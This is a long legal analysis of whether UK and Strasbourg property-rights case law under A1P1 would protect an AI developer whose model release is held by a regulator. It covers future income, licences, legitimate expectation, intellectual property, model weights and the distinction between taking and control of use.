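Solaria, which supplied panels, also claimed compensation over the solar scheme, but the High Court struck out its claim in 2019. According to Goudie (2019), in *ECHR Article A1P1*, the judge held that contractual rights must have a monetary value that the owner can market. The Court of Appeal disagreed on this point in *Solaria Energy UK Ltd v Department for Business, Energy And Industrial Strategy* (2020). Coulson, by then a Court of Appeal judge, was on the panel. A law firm note by Max Sherrard explains that a signed commercial contract is, on the face of it, a possession once the parties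 have begun to perform it. Whether the company can transfer the contract to somebody else is a factor but not the test.

An AI developer with a model on hold could probably rely on a signed agreement to supply that model to a bank from a fixed date, much as HomeSun could rely on the leases that both sides had signed. A waiting list is closer to the 5,703 leases that customers had only requested. Many contracts will be harder to classify, such as one that promises a customer access to whichever models the developer chooses to offer. The developer can keep that promise with its older models, so the hold arguably doesn't reduce the contract's value.

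### The economist's objection, and Lord Dyson's reply

HomeSun's barrister, Sam Grodzinski QC, told the Court of Appeal that the line Coulson had drawn made no economic sense. Somebody buying HomeSun on 31 October 2011 would have looked at the thousands of customers who had asked for a lease, estimated how many would go ahead, and paid extra for them. Because HomeSun could have had that money the same day, Grodzinski argued, the value of those customers was a present asset. He relied on Parker's analysis, which judges had by then called "powerful" and "very convincing". On Grodzinski's reading, A1P1 does not cover income that is merely possible and that nobody would pay for today, but it does cover a customer base that a buyer can put a price on, including the customers who are about to sign.

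Lord Dyson, the Master of the Rolls, gave the leading judgment. He rejected this argument, though he described it as "grounded in sensible economic theory and the realities of commercial life".

His first reason was that UK courts normally follow clear Strasbourg case law, and the Strasbourg court had consistently said that goodwill can be a possession and future income cannot. Even if economists would draw the line differently, that was not a reason for the Court of Appeal to do so.

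Dyson also tried to explain why a court must distinguish the present value of future income, which is not a possession, from the present value of a business that has the capacity to earn profits, which may be one. That capacity comes from the reputation the business has built through past work. He drew on a 1901 tax case, *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Muller & Co's Margarine*, which described goodwill as the one thing that distinguishes an old-established business from a new one. A contract that a company has secured is a product of its past work, but one it only hopes to secure is not. Dyson admitted that the distinction might make little practical sense to an accountant.

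In the example above, suppose that customers have signed contracts for £4 million of the £10 million the company expects in the first year. Those contracts are worth £3.64 million today, and a hold that prevents the company from performing them affects a possession. The other £6 million, worth £5.45 million today, is money the company hoped to earn from new customers. A court applying *Breyer* recognises only the signed contracts as a possession, even though a buyer would have paid for both.

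The explanation is weaker than the appeal to authority. HomeSun had already found the customers, surveyed their homes and sent them the paperwork for the leases it lost, and by Dyson's own account a company's past efforts create goodwill. The real difference between the second and third groups of leases is that HomeSun could have enforced one and not the other. A rule based on enforceable rights is workable, and fairly sensible if the aim is to stop every change of policy from turning into a property claim, but it has little to do with reputation.

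### School fees and the test of an enforceable claim

The Court of Appeal came close to saying so in February 2026. Four small evangelical Christian schools had challenged the Finance Act 2025, which imposed value added tax (VAT) on private school fees. They argued that the tax threatened their survival and therefore damaged their goodwill. The Divisional Court had ruled against them because they had no evidence that the tax had reduced the present market value of their goodwill.

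In *The King on the application of BYL v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2026), the Court of Appeal reached the same result for slightly different reasons. The schools feared that parents would take their children away and that new pupils would not come. But no parent had broken a contract or had a duty to keep a child at the school. The schools simply expected less income than before, and under the distinction drawn in *Breyer*, expected income is not a possession.

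The three judges preferred to ask whether the business has an enforceable claim to the income. They thought this was clearer, "for present purposes at least", than trying to separate "marketable" goodwill from future income. They gave Rix's two reasons: the value of any business reflects what it will earn, and the Strasbourg court has protected professional clienteles that might be difficult to sell. Dyson had said that a "right to a future income stream" is not a possession. The judges explained that he must have meant an expectation of income, because a legally enforceable right to income would be a possession.

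The new test is easier to apply, but it does not fit easily with *Van Marle*, where the Strasbourg court protected the Dutch accountants' clientele even though they had no enforceable claim to next year's fees. The phrase "for present purposes at least" suggests the judges knew they had not settled everything. It is therefore unclear whether an AI company's monthly subscribers would count as a possession. The company has won them through its past work, as the accountants won their clients, but they can leave by giving notice, like the schools' parents.

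The answer may depend partly on what the state's measure does to those customers. VAT made the schools more expensive but left them free to teach anyone who would pay. Sir James Eadie KC, for the government, accepted that the schools would have had a stronger argument if the business's existence had been in jeopardy. "That must be right", the Court of Appeal replied. If a measure caused a school to shut, with the loss of all its existing custom as well as its prospects, that might interfere with its possessions. The judges compared this with *Breyer*, where the court had to assume that installing solar systems was no longer viable for the companies. The schools' evidence contained only concerns about viability, so it did not show a loss of that kind.

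A start-up with one product could make some use of this concession if a regulator suspended the product and its customers left. The concession is much less useful to a large developer that has to wait six months to release a new model. That developer keeps its existing customers and still charges them for the old model, so its loss is mostly the extra business the new one would have attracted.

The court added that even if the tax did interfere with possessions, the interference was justified. Its conclusion on future income was therefore not the only reason the schools lost.

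### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court gave the claimants permission to appeal on 22 May 2026. Its case summaries, *R (Emmanuel School (Derby) Limited) v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2026) for the Christian schools and *R (on the application of BYL) v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2026) for the Charedi family, both list the right to property among the issues. The hearing opened on Tuesday 1 December before Lord Sales, Lord Hamblen, Lord Leggatt, Lord Stephens and Lady Simler, the panel named beforehand in Jewish News' *Supreme Court to hear Charedi Jewish family's challenge to VAT*. White (2026) reported in *Private Schools' VAT Not Discrimination, Top UK Court Told* that it continued on the Wednesday. The justices will give their decision later.

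The Supreme Court justices might not address future income. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court grants permission to appeal dismissal of legal challenge* reported that the claimants had permission on all grounds, which would include the ruling that the schools had lost no possession. But Christian Today's *UK Supreme Court to hear Christian schools' challenge to VAT* described the schools' permission as covering a central ground about proportionality, and Law & Religion UK's *VAT on independent school fees* gave the ground as whether the policy strikes a fair balance. If the latter two are correct, the justices could decide the case on whether the tax was justified and leave the Court of Appeal's approach to possessions in place.

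The Christian schools' barrister, Bruno Quintavalle, told the justices that two evangelical Christian schools had already closed, according to Jewish News' *Supreme Court begins hearing challenge to VAT on private school fees*. This bears on the concession about closures. If the justices accept that the tax caused these two, they will be much better placed than the Court of Appeal was to decide whether closing a business interferes with its goodwill.

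Until they do, *Breyer* and *BYL* bind the High Court. The Supreme Court is free to prefer Grodzinski's argument, but it too normally follows a settled line of Strasbourg cases, and Lord Bingham's statement of the rule in *Countryside Alliance* would be an obstacle.

### Income lost in the Covid closures

A temporary hold is less drastic than closing a business for good, and the Covid pandemic led to many temporary closures. If the Strasbourg court had treated the revenue that shops and gyms lost as a possession, a company with a product on hold could have used the same argument. Several Slovak businesses brought claims that allowed the court to decide this question.

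In *Toromag, S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2022), the owners of five fitness centres complained that they had lost future income and some of their clientele when the Slovak public health authority closed their gyms between March and May 2020. The Strasbourg court rejected their applications as an abuse of the right to apply, without deciding whether the lost income and clientele counted as possessions. The owners had told the court that they could not challenge the closures in Slovakia, but had not mentioned that they were already doing so in the Constitutional Court. Four of them had also left out the financial aid that the government said they had received.

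In *Scheffer and Others v. Slovakia* (2025), the court dealt with 48 applications about later closures, none of which succeeded. The following May, it dealt with three more companies in *Denim Retail S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2026). It rejected one application as an abuse, again because of undisclosed aid, and considered the substance of the other two. A ski-lift operator that could not open between 1 January and 18 April 2021 put its lost income at €178,466. Panta Rhei, a chain of 68 bookshops and 15 cafés, said it lost about €3.5 million in profits that year, before counting state aid of nearly €2.2 million.

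The court never said whether any of this was a possession. It rejected the companies' arguments that the health authority had no power to order the closures and that there were too few legal safeguards, and it accepted that the closures protected public health. It then found that neither company had carried an excessive burden, partly because the closures were not the only cause of their losses and partly because the state had given them substantial support. The Slovak decisions therefore neither applied nor undermined the rule that excludes future income. A UK judge faced with a hold on an AI model could likewise assume that the developer has lost a possession and ask only whether the state was entitled to interfere with it.

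## Do licences, approvals and access to a market count as possessions?

A company that can't claim its expected sales as a possession may still be able to claim the permission it needed to make them. The Strasbourg court has protected licensed businesses under A1P1 since the 1980s. A UK clearance rule would require frontier AI developers to get permission too, as restaurants, banks and broadcasters already must.

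Protection depends mostly on how far the company has got in obtaining and using a licence. A licence that a company already trades on is usually a possession, but a company that is refused its first licence usually has no possession to rely on. A few companies fall in between because they hold a licence but cannot use it until the state does something else. The leading case on this situation concerns an Italian television company, and it is probably the closest the Strasbourg court has come to deciding a case about a delayed product launch.

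### Losing a licence that the business already uses

In 1983 the Swedish authorities withdrew the alcohol licence of Le Cardinal, a restaurant in Helsingborg, because of discrepancies in its accounts, and the restaurant closed. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the Strasbourg court held that the economic interests connected with running the restaurant were possessions. The licence was one of the main conditions for carrying on the business, and losing it had damaged the restaurant's goodwill and value. The company still lost its property claim, because states have a lot of latitude in alcohol policy and the court thought Sweden had struck a fair balance.

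The Strasbourg court did, however, find a violation of A1P1 in *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova*, where the regulator had invalidated both licences of the country's largest internet provider. Megadat, which put its market share at about 70%, had moved offices without telling the regulator in time. Of the 91 companies that the regulator had caught in similar lapses, only Megadat lost its licences. The court's case-law bulletin, European Court of Human Rights (2008), described the company's breach of the rules as "purely formal".

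László Vékony, who owned a family grocery in Hungary, also won his case, *Vékony v Hungary* (2015). His shop had sold tobacco under licence since the 1990s, and tobacco brought in about a third of its turnover. Hungary then made tobacco retailing a state monopoly and invited shopkeepers to compete for a limited number of concessions. The authorities rejected Vékony's application without giving reasons. The court treated his old licence as a possession and found a violation, partly because Hungary had offered existing retailers neither compensation nor any preference in the competition.

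Losing a licence can interfere with a company's possessions even if the company can carry on other business. The European Court of Human Rights' business guide gives the example of Bimer, a Moldovan firm that lost its licence for a duty-free shop but could still have run ordinary shops. The guide also includes the case of an Irish mussel farm that needed a new authorisation every year to collect mussel seed. The authorisation was a possession, and a temporary ban on collecting the seed interfered with it. So if a UK regulator approved a model and then ordered a six-month pause, the developer could probably persuade the Strasbourg court that it had a possession, even if it went on selling its other models.

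UK courts have been less willing to treat licences as possessions. Colleges need a sponsor licence to recruit most students from abroad, and the immigration authorities withdrew New London College's. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that the licence was not a possession, because the college could not transfer it and it had no market value. On that approach, a licence holder has to show that the withdrawal damaged something else, such as goodwill that it could have sold. The Supreme Court dismissed the college's appeal in 2013 without dealing with the right to property.

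A regulator's approval of a named AI model would probably be much like a sponsor licence. The developer could not sell the approval separately, and nobody else would have a use for it. The Solaria ruling made transferability only one factor, which may have weakened the reasoning in *New London College*. But Solaria was about contracts, and the High Court would probably still consider itself bound by *New London College* on licences.

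The London and Strasbourg approaches may differ less in practice than they appear to. The Swedish case depended on the restaurant's goodwill and value as well as its licence, and a college or developer with established goodwill can rely on it in either place. The approaches differ most when the licence is new and the business has not yet built up any customers under it. A developer would be in that position if the regulator approved its model in May and the Home Secretary stopped it in June.

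### Applying for a licence and not getting one

A company that has never held a licence has to show a legitimate expectation of one. The phrase comes from *Pine Valley v Ireland* (1991). A company had bought land in County Dublin in reliance on outline planning permission for industrial building, and Ireland's Supreme Court later ruled that the minister had never had the power to grant it. The Strasbourg court held that the applicants had a legitimate expectation of being able to develop the land. The planning authority could not have revoked the permission, so the court regarded it as part of the property. However, the court found that the interference with their property was justified. Some of the applicants won a separate discrimination claim because Ireland had validated other owners' permissions but not theirs.

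The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, set out the limits of legitimate expectation in *Kopecký v Slovakia* (2004). Mr Kopecký wanted the return of gold and silver coins that the communist authorities had confiscated from his father. Slovak law required him to show where the coins were when the restitution law came into force, and he couldn't. His claim therefore lacked a sufficient basis in national law and was not a possession. According to the European Court of Human Rights' property guide, an expectation must be more concrete than a hope and rest on a legal provision or a legal act, such as a court decision. If the claimant and the state disagree about what national law means and the national courts side with the state, there is no legitimate expectation.

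This makes it very hard to claim a discretionary approval as a possession before the authority has given it. If, by law, a regulator *may* approve a product once it is satisfied about safety, the applicant has a right to a lawful decision but not to approval, so it can't argue in court that it already owns the approval.

A dispute over a Lithuanian data centre shows how complete this obstacle can be. In July 2016 a technology company, Arcus Novus, asked the authorities to confirm that the centre, planned for a site near Vilnius, was compatible with national security. A government commission refused the following month. *UAB AmberCore DC and UAB Arcus Novus v. Lithuania* (2023) records the commission's findings that four Russian citizens controlled the company through businesses abroad and that one of them had worked for firms linked to the Russian state. The Lithuanian security service thought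 Russian intelligence could use the centre to intercept data, disrupt Lithuanian networks or attack other countries. Arcus Novus and its subsidiary AmberCore denied any such intention, but the Lithuanian courts upheld the refusal.

The two companies told the Strasbourg court that they had lost money because they could not build. The court dismissed the property complaint as outside the scope of A1P1, so it did not have to decide whether the refusal was proportionate or whether Lithuania could have dealt with the risk in a milder way. The companies also lost their complaint that the Lithuanian courts had relied on secret evidence. According to a press release, European Court of Human Rights (2023), the commission had given explicit reasons from the beginning, so the companies should have known why they had not received clearance.

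A developer that failed to get clearance for a model on security grounds would be in much the same position as AmberCore if it claimed that the clearance itself was a possession. Spending money on the application, however much, would not turn the approval into one. But unlike AmberCore, which had not yet built its data centre, the developer would already have a finished model, and copyright and patents are possessions. After *AmberCore*, the developer therefore has a reason to base its claim on the model and say as little as possible about the missing approval.

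Whether a company has met the conditions for a licence also matters. A Portuguese wind-farm company needed a study of its turbines' noise to get an operating licence, but had not produced one. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that the company had no legitimate expectation of the licence. A developer that had not finished the safety tests required for clearance would have no legitimate expectation of clearance either.

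### When the authority has to say yes

The position changes if the law leaves the authority no choice. Infinis, a British renewable energy company, asked the energy regulator Ofgem to accredit two of its generating stations. Accreditation would have entitled it to certificates that electricity suppliers needed to buy. Ofgem refused because it had misread the rules. In 2011 the High Court held that the stations met the statutory conditions, that Ofgem had therefore been obliged to accredit them, and that the company's entitlement was a possession. (The court also awarded damages.)

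Infinis had no accreditation when Ofgem refused its application, just as AmberCore had no clearance, but its argument about national law turned out to be right. If the High Court had agreed with Ofgem, Infinis would have had a claim that national law did not support, as Mr Kopecký did. A developer in a similar dispute would have to win its argument about the AI statute before it could rely on A1P1.

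The wording of a clearance rule could therefore decide whether a developer has a possession. Suppose an AI Act says the regulator "must approve a model that scores below the published limit on each listed test". A developer whose model had passed every test could make the same argument as Infinis. If the Act instead says the regulator "may approve a model if it considers the remaining risk acceptable", the developer has no comparable argument, even with identical test results. The proposals published in 2026 are closer to the second wording. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' test of "unacceptable" risks, for example, requires someone to judge what is acceptable.

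There is one exception to the rule that a pending application is not a possession. In 2007 the Grand Chamber accepted that an application by the brewer Anheuser-Busch to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal gave rise to property interests, although registration was still conditional. But companies can sell or license a trade mark application, and it gives them priority over later applicants. An application to an AI safety regulator would have no such value to anyone else, so I doubt a court would extend the exception that far.

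### Holding a licence and being unable to use it

On 28 July 1999 Italy granted the company Centro Europa 7 a licence for a national television channel. The licence entitled it to three frequencies covering 80% of the country and gave it 24 months to bring its equipment up to standard. The company did not get the frequencies because other channels were still using them. Italy's competition rules required some existing channels, including Retequattro, owned by Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset group, to give up their frequencies, but Parliament kept passing transitional laws that let them continue using them. Centro Europa 7 could not broadcast until 30 June 2009, nearly ten years after it received the licence.

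The company spent most of that time in the Italian courts. The courts held that the authorities had to deal with its request for frequencies, but that the courts could not allocate any themselves. In January 2009 Italy's highest administrative court awarded the company €1,041,418, according to the legal newsletter IRIS. The award covered only the period from 2004.

In *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the Grand Chamber held that the company had a possession. The Italian government had argued that it did not, because the licence did not automatically entitle it to frequencies, the Italian courts had refused to order any, and nobody had revoked the licence. The Grand Chamber found that, given the terms of the licence and the law at the time, the company could reasonably have expected the authorities to do what was needed within the 24 months. Without frequencies, the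 licence was "deprived of its substance". The Italian courts had turned down the company's request because of a general rule about what administrative courts can order, not because the request lacked merit.

The court said the Italian measures were "in essence" aimed at "delaying the start-up date", a description that a developer's lawyers would certainly quote. It classed the measures as a control of use. It found a violation of A1P1 by fourteen votes to three because the transitional laws were too vague for the company to foresee when it could begin. One extension, for example, had no fixed end date and ran until the regulator had completed an investigation. Having found a violation on that ground, the court did not consider whether the delay served the general interest.

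Centro Europa 7 claimed about €2.17 billion in financial losses, mostly lost earnings, which it estimated from Retequattro's profits. The court awarded €10 million for all damage, less than 0.5% of the claim. It accepted that the company had lost real opportunities, but said nobody could know how well a new venture would have done. The judges agreed the sum by nine votes to eight. Three dissenters thought the court should have obtained an expert valuation first, and two others thought the Italian award had already settled the matter.

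Nina Vajić, a judge in the majority, thought the court did not need to rely on legitimate expectation, because the business interests attached to the licence were already a possession. Her reasoning would help a developer that had an approval but no official timetable.

### How close is that to a delayed launch?

The facts of Centro Europa 7 are very close to those of a held AI release. The company had a possession even though it had no viewers, advertising income or established channel, and the state had only delayed its start, not banned its product. A developer waiting to release a model could describe its own position in the same way.

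But Centro Europa 7 had won a public competition and held a licence, whereas a developer under a clearance rule would still be waiting for the equivalent. The case helps once the regulator has approved the model and something else prevents the launch, for example because the approval depends on a final test that AISI never schedules or on registration rules that ministers never make. The case would also fit a timed order issued after approval fairly well.

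The court considered what would have happened if the company had been able to broadcast from 2001, when the 24 months for setting up the system ran out, rather than from the day after it received the licence. Suppose an AI Act requires the regulator to approve, within 90 days, any model that passes the listed tests. A developer applies on 1 March with a model that passes, and hears nothing until 1 September. By analogy with the Italian case, the developer could complain about the three months after 30 May, but hardly about the 90 days that the Act allowed.

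A government could reduce this risk by writing the possibility of a hold into every approval. If the approval includes a term that the Home Secretary may pause the launch for up to six months, the developer can't easily claim that it expected an uninterrupted launch. The developer might still have a possession, but the term would count against it when a court weighed the burden on it.

### Is access to a market protected?

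The arguments so far depend on the developer having an official permission or a right to one. It might prefer the broader argument that being able to sell in the UK is valuable in itself, and that a hold takes this away. Its best authority would be *Könyv-Tár v Hungary* (2018).

Three Hungarian schoolbook distributors had no exclusive rights, but over the years they had built close relations with local schools. In 2011 and 2012 Hungary reorganised the trade and gave it to a state-run distributor. The Strasbourg court held that the companies' clientele was a possession and that the new monopoly had destroyed it. It found a violation because Hungary had paid them no compensation and done little to soften the change, and they had no realistic way to rebuild the business elsewhere.

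The Hungarian companies would probably have lost in the Court of Appeal. A school that bought its books from them one year had no duty to do so the next, so on the approach in the school fees case they had lost only future income. A UK judge could try to reconcile the cases by relying on the Court of Appeal's concession about businesses that have to close, because the Hungarian monopoly left the companies with almost no schoolbook trade.

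If the judge couldn't reconcile them, the High Court would normally have to follow binding UK case law, even if a Strasbourg judgment appeared to conflict with it. The House of Lords set out this rule in *Kay v Lambeth* in 2006. The developer might have to take the case to the Supreme Court or to Strasbourg, and a six-month hold would be long over by then.

Even in Strasbourg, the court in *Könyv-Tár* protected customers that the companies already had, not access to a market as such. An earlier case, decided by the European Commission of Human Rights in 1995, involved Greek customs agents who lost much of their work when Greece joined the European single market and stopped clearing goods from other member states through customs. The Commission held that their volume of business, with no fixed income or guaranteed turnover, was not a possession. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, but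 neither would help a company that has no customers yet.

The passage in *Centro Europa 7* about the need for "effective access to the market" comes from the part of the judgment on freedom of expression, where the court was worried that two groups dominated Italian television. A developer could not simply rely on that passage under A1P1, where the company won because it had a licence.

### Why ministers' promises don't create an expectation

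British governments have said many encouraging things to AI companies. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper of March 2023, said that ministers did not intend to put their new principles into law straight away. A developer might say that it invested in the UK because of statements like this.

Political statements and white papers would not give the company a possession. In a 2008 decision about property confiscated in Czechoslovakia, the claimant relied on supportive statements by members of the government. The European Court of Human Rights held that such political statements create no legitimate expectation. It reached the same result in a 2017 Polish case, where the claimant could point to a statute that promised a further statute, which parliament never passed. A white paper is weaker than either a statute or a personal commitment to one claimant, because it describes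 a policy and does not address whether a particular company may release a particular model.

A broken government promise can strengthen a claim by someone who already has a possession. Ukraine had banned the sale of farmland and repeatedly promised to lift the ban, but kept extending it without good reason. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the landowners' rights, and the broken promises were an important part of its reasoning. Similarly, if a minister announced that a hold would end in March and then renewed it twice without explanation, a developer with signed contracts could use the announcement as evidence that the state had treated it unfairly.

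English administrative law has its own doctrine of legitimate expectation, which is easy to confuse with the Convention's. It sometimes lets a court hold a public authority to a clear and unqualified promise, whether or not any property is involved. A developer with a letter from the regulator saying "we will not delay this model" should probably start with this doctrine. General statements of support for innovation are too vague under either doctrine, and a minister's promise cannot prevent Parliament from passing an Act.

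### Products that needed no permission

These licence cases fit an AI developer awkwardly, because a developer doesn't currently need a licence to release a model. If Parliament introduced a hold next year, the developer would have no licence to lose and no application that the state had failed to deal with.

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a business can have a possession without a licence if the law never required one. It would be odd if the developer were worse off than a licensed business just because it didn't need a licence. Leopold Oklešen ran a funeral business in Slovenia when anybody could do so, until the law made funerals a public service for municipalities to provide. The court accepted that his practice was a possession while the market was open. The Hungarian schoolbook companies are another example.

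In these cases, though, the court protected an existing business, not the freedom to start one. Everybody in the UK is free to launch an AI model, so it makes little sense to call that freedom an asset belonging to any one person or company. If a new law suspends a model that British customers already use, the developer can point to the customers and contracts it won when it needed no permission. If the law stops a model that has not yet been released, the developer has to identify some other possession.

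The most obvious possession is the model itself. The developer owned it before the hold and was free to sell it, so it can argue that the new law restricts the use of its property. Some Hungarian advertising companies made a similar argument about their roadside billboards after a new law stopped them from using them beside roads. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights found that the law had interfered with the companies' possessions. They still owned the billboards and could have sold them for parts, but the billboards had lost their value for their main purpose. A UK hold would do less damage to a model that its developer could still sell in every other country. But the argument has the great advantage of not depending on a licence, a promise or any British customers, although a foreign developer would still have to satisfy the rules on jurisdiction.

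## Does a hold control the use of a product or take it away?

A developer that bases its claim on the model itself has to say what it owns. It usually owns the code that trains and runs the model, the trade mark on the model's name, many trade secrets, and the weights. A release hold leaves all of these with the developer but temporarily stops it from selling access to the model in the UK. Courts have nearly always classed bans on selling a product as control of use, even when the ban closed a business down.

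The classification matters mainly because a state that takes property normally has to compensate the owner, whereas a state that controls its use normally does not, even if the owner loses a great deal. A developer will therefore want to show that the hold is as close to a taking as possible. Its chances depend on how long the hold lasts, what else the developer can do with the model in the meantime and, to some extent, what kind of property a model is.

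### Which parts of a model are possessions?

The leading case on intellectual property is *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007), a dispute over the Budweiser trade mark. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that A1P1 covers intellectual property as such. A concurring opinion, reproduced in the case-law database Lexploria, agreed that it applies to "intellectual property in general" as well as to registered trade marks. Portugal's Supreme Court had preferred a Czech rival's claim to the name because of a 1986 treaty between Portugal and Czechoslovakia. Anheuser-Busch still lost, because the Grand Chamber found nothing arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable in that decision.

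A developer can therefore be fairly confident that its trade marks and the copyright in its code count as possessions, since UK law protects computer programs as literary works. Trade secrets are a little less certain, because English judges have long been reluctant to call confidential information property. But the meaning of "possession" under A1P1 does not depend on national property law, and in a 2010 dispute over a Nottinghamshire waste contract, Lord Justice Rix was prepared to treat valuable commercial information as a possession.

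The weights are worth the most and are the hardest to classify. Copyright normally protects the creative choices of a human author, but a training process calculates the weights. They also don't fit easily into English property law, which traditionally recognised only physical things and rights enforceable in court. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a digital thing can be property even if it falls into neither group. However, the Act doesn't specify which digital things qualify, and the lawyers who proposed it were thinking mainly of crypto-tokens. Only one person can control a token at a time, whereas anybody with a copy of the weights can run the model.

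No court appears to have decided whether model weights are a possession under A1P1. A court would probably say that they are, at least while the developer keeps them secret. According to the European Court of Human Rights' property guide, the circumstances as a whole must give the applicant title to a "substantive interest". Secret weights should meet that test, because they cost a great deal to produce, other companies will pay to use them, and the developer can stop people from taking them. The argument is weaker for a developer that has published its weights or plans to, because publishing them gives up the secrecy and much of the developer's control over who uses them.

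### Does owning a product include a right to sell it?

Even if a court accepts that every part of the model is a possession, the government can still argue that the hold has not interfered with any of them, because intellectual property rights only entitle their owner to stop other people from doing things.

Tobacco companies faced this argument when they challenged plain packaging. Regulations that came into force in May 2016 required cigarette packs to be a drab brown, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. British American Tobacco argued that registering a trade mark had given it a positive right to use the mark on its products. JT International and Imperial made the more modest argument that the rules restricted freedoms that came with registration. In *Tobacco Packaging Appeals* (2016), the Court of Appeal decided that registration gives no right to use a mark. Traders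 have put their names on goods since Roman times without needing permission, and registration adds only the power to stop competitors from using a confusingly similar sign.

The judges said that copyright and patents work in the same way. An author may publish a book because nothing forbids it, and copyright then lets the author prevent others from copying it. A patent gives an inventor no right to manufacture the invention. On this reasoning, a developer under a hold keeps everything that copyright gives it, including the right to sue a rival that copies its code. It has lost the general freedom to sell a lawful product, which is hard to call its possession.

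In the tobacco case, the judges accepted the government's account of what a trade mark is, but they still treated the packaging rules as a control on the use of the marks and asked whether the rules struck a fair balance. A developer could probably get the same treatment for its copyright and trade marks. The government's point would then affect how much the developer has lost, but it would not stop the court from hearing the claim.

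The developer would have a stronger case if the court treated the weights as a thing, like a crate of wine. Owning a crate of wine includes being allowed to use and sell it, so a ban on sales plainly restricts the use of a possession. But this doesn't entitle the owner to sell either, because banning sales is a familiar way for a state to control the use of property, which A1P1 expressly allows.

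### How do courts tell a taking from a control?

A court first considers whether the owner has lost legal title to the possession. If so, the state has usually taken it away. In one case, the Turkish authorities let people build a hotel on the coast. A couple of years later, Turkish courts cancelled the owners' title and ordered the building's demolition. The Strasbourg court readily classed this as a deprivation.

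If the owner still has title, the court asks whether the owner can still make any meaningful use of the possession in practice. It rarely finds a deprivation at this stage. The standard example of one is *Papamichalopoulos v Greece* (1993). In 1967, under the military dictatorship, the Greek state transferred private land to a navy fund, which built a naval base and a holiday resort for officers on it. The owners never formally lost their title, but they could not use the land, sell it or get it back. In a later British case about salmon fishing, the government's side said that this was the only such taking in the decided cases.

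An owner can lose a large part of the income from a possession without the possession being taken away. When Austria cut the rents that landlords could charge under existing leases, the Strasbourg court held that this was a control of use because the landlords still had their buildings.

The state can even take something permanently without the court calling it a deprivation. A German company, AGOSI, sold gold coins under a contract that let it keep ownership until the buyers paid. The buyers tried to smuggle the coins into the UK, and customs officers confiscated them. AGOSI had done nothing wrong and never got its coins back. In *AGOSI v United Kingdom* (1986), the Strasbourg court held that the import ban was a control of use, and that the confiscation was too because it was meant to enforce the ban.

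That reasoning could affect the most extreme power in the proposals of 2026, the forfeiture and destruction of a model's weights under the ControlAI draft. This looks like the clearest possible case of deprivation. But a government could cite *AGOSI* and say that destroying the weights simply enforces a rule about what people may build. (A forced sale is different again. In a case about a fibre broadband company that its owners had to sell on national security grounds, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that this was a deprivation, according to CaseMine's *L1T FM Holdings Ltd & Anor, R (On the Application Of)*.)

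Courts have consistently treated bans on selling goods as control of use. After the BSE crisis, the UK banned the sale of meat removed from the heads of cattle. Pinnacle Meat Processors, whose business was removing that meat, had to close. The European Commission of Human Rights still called the ban a control, partly because the company could use its premises and equipment for another business. The Strasbourg court took the same view of the handgun ban and of Mr Vékony's loss of his Hungarian tobacco licence. The Court of Appeal concluded from the Vékony case that it matters whether the measure is part of a general scheme of regulation. A clearance rule for all frontier AI models would be such a scheme. A timed order against one developer is less clearly part of one, but an earlier British case suggests that it too would be a control of use.

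### One producer's cheese

In May 1998, health officials linked a case of E. coli O157 to Caerphilly cheese made by Duckett's, a small producer in Somerset. The bacterium can kill people, and even a very small number can make someone ill. The Health Secretary banned all trade in Duckett's cheese by emergency order under the Food Safety Act 1990.

James Aldridge's Eastside Cheese Company bought young Caerphilly from Duckett's, matured it and sold it under a different name. When the order took effect, he still owned his stock but could not sell it. The stock was later destroyed. Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, shows that an MP asked what compensation Aldridge had received for the destruction and whether his cheese had come from the same batch as the contaminated samples. Gisela Stuart, a health minister, replied that officials had found the bacterium in Duckett's cheese made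 in the same place, by the same methods and under the same conditions.

Eastside challenged the order and won in the High Court. The judge thought the minister should have left the matter to local food officers, who could have stopped the sales under a different power that carried a right to compensation in some circumstances. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 1999 in *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte Eastside Cheese*. The judges accepted that the order had paralysed two businesses, but they classed it as a control of use, partly because it did not transfer the cheese to anyone and its purpose was to restrain the use of property in the public interest.

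The order resembled the timed orders that some people now want for AI. It dealt with one company's product, took effect at once, and rested on a danger to the public that officials had just discovered. It also shows that some of a developer's best points would do little to establish that a hold takes its product away rather than controlling its use. A developer might say that the government had singled it out, but the cheese order also named a single producer. It might say that its model will be out of date before the hold ends, but cheese loses its value faster than a model does, and Aldridge lost all of his cheese.

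The AI developer would also lose less than Aldridge did, which makes a deprivation harder to prove. Its model weights do not spoil, and a UK order leaves it free to sell the model in other countries. It can also keep using the model for its own research, unless the order forbids that.

### Brands that companies own but can hardly use

The tobacco companies had a stronger argument than Aldridge in one respect, because the packaging rules had no end date. They argued that a logo customers would never see again was worthless, so the state had in substance taken it. In the Administrative Court, Mr Justice Green rejected this argument in *R. (on the application of British American Tobacco (UK) Ltd)* (2016), and the appeal judges agreed six months later.

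The judges looked at what the companies could still do with their UK trade marks, which remained on the register. The companies could sell the marks, or use them to take action against counterfeiters, unauthorised importers and makers of e-cigarettes with similar branding. They could show them to wholesalers and in trade magazines, and could still print the brand names on packs in the permitted typeface. The judges accepted that these uses were worth far less than the right to put a logo in front of smokers. But the companies kept their title and some use of the marks, so there was no deprivation.

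The companies had an even weaker case on their EU-wide trade marks. At least 25 member states still allowed branded cigarette packs, so the judges thought it "unarguable" that the UK had deprived anyone of those marks.

It therefore matters which asset a developer says it has lost. If the asset is the model, which the developer sells all over the world, a UK hold affects only a small part of its use. A court would probably view the model as the judges viewed the EU trade marks. If the asset exists only in the UK, sales elsewhere are irrelevant. A British subsidiary with an exclusive right to sell the model in the UK could argue that a hold prevents it from using that right at all. It would still own the right when the hold ended, but could do little or nothing with it until then.

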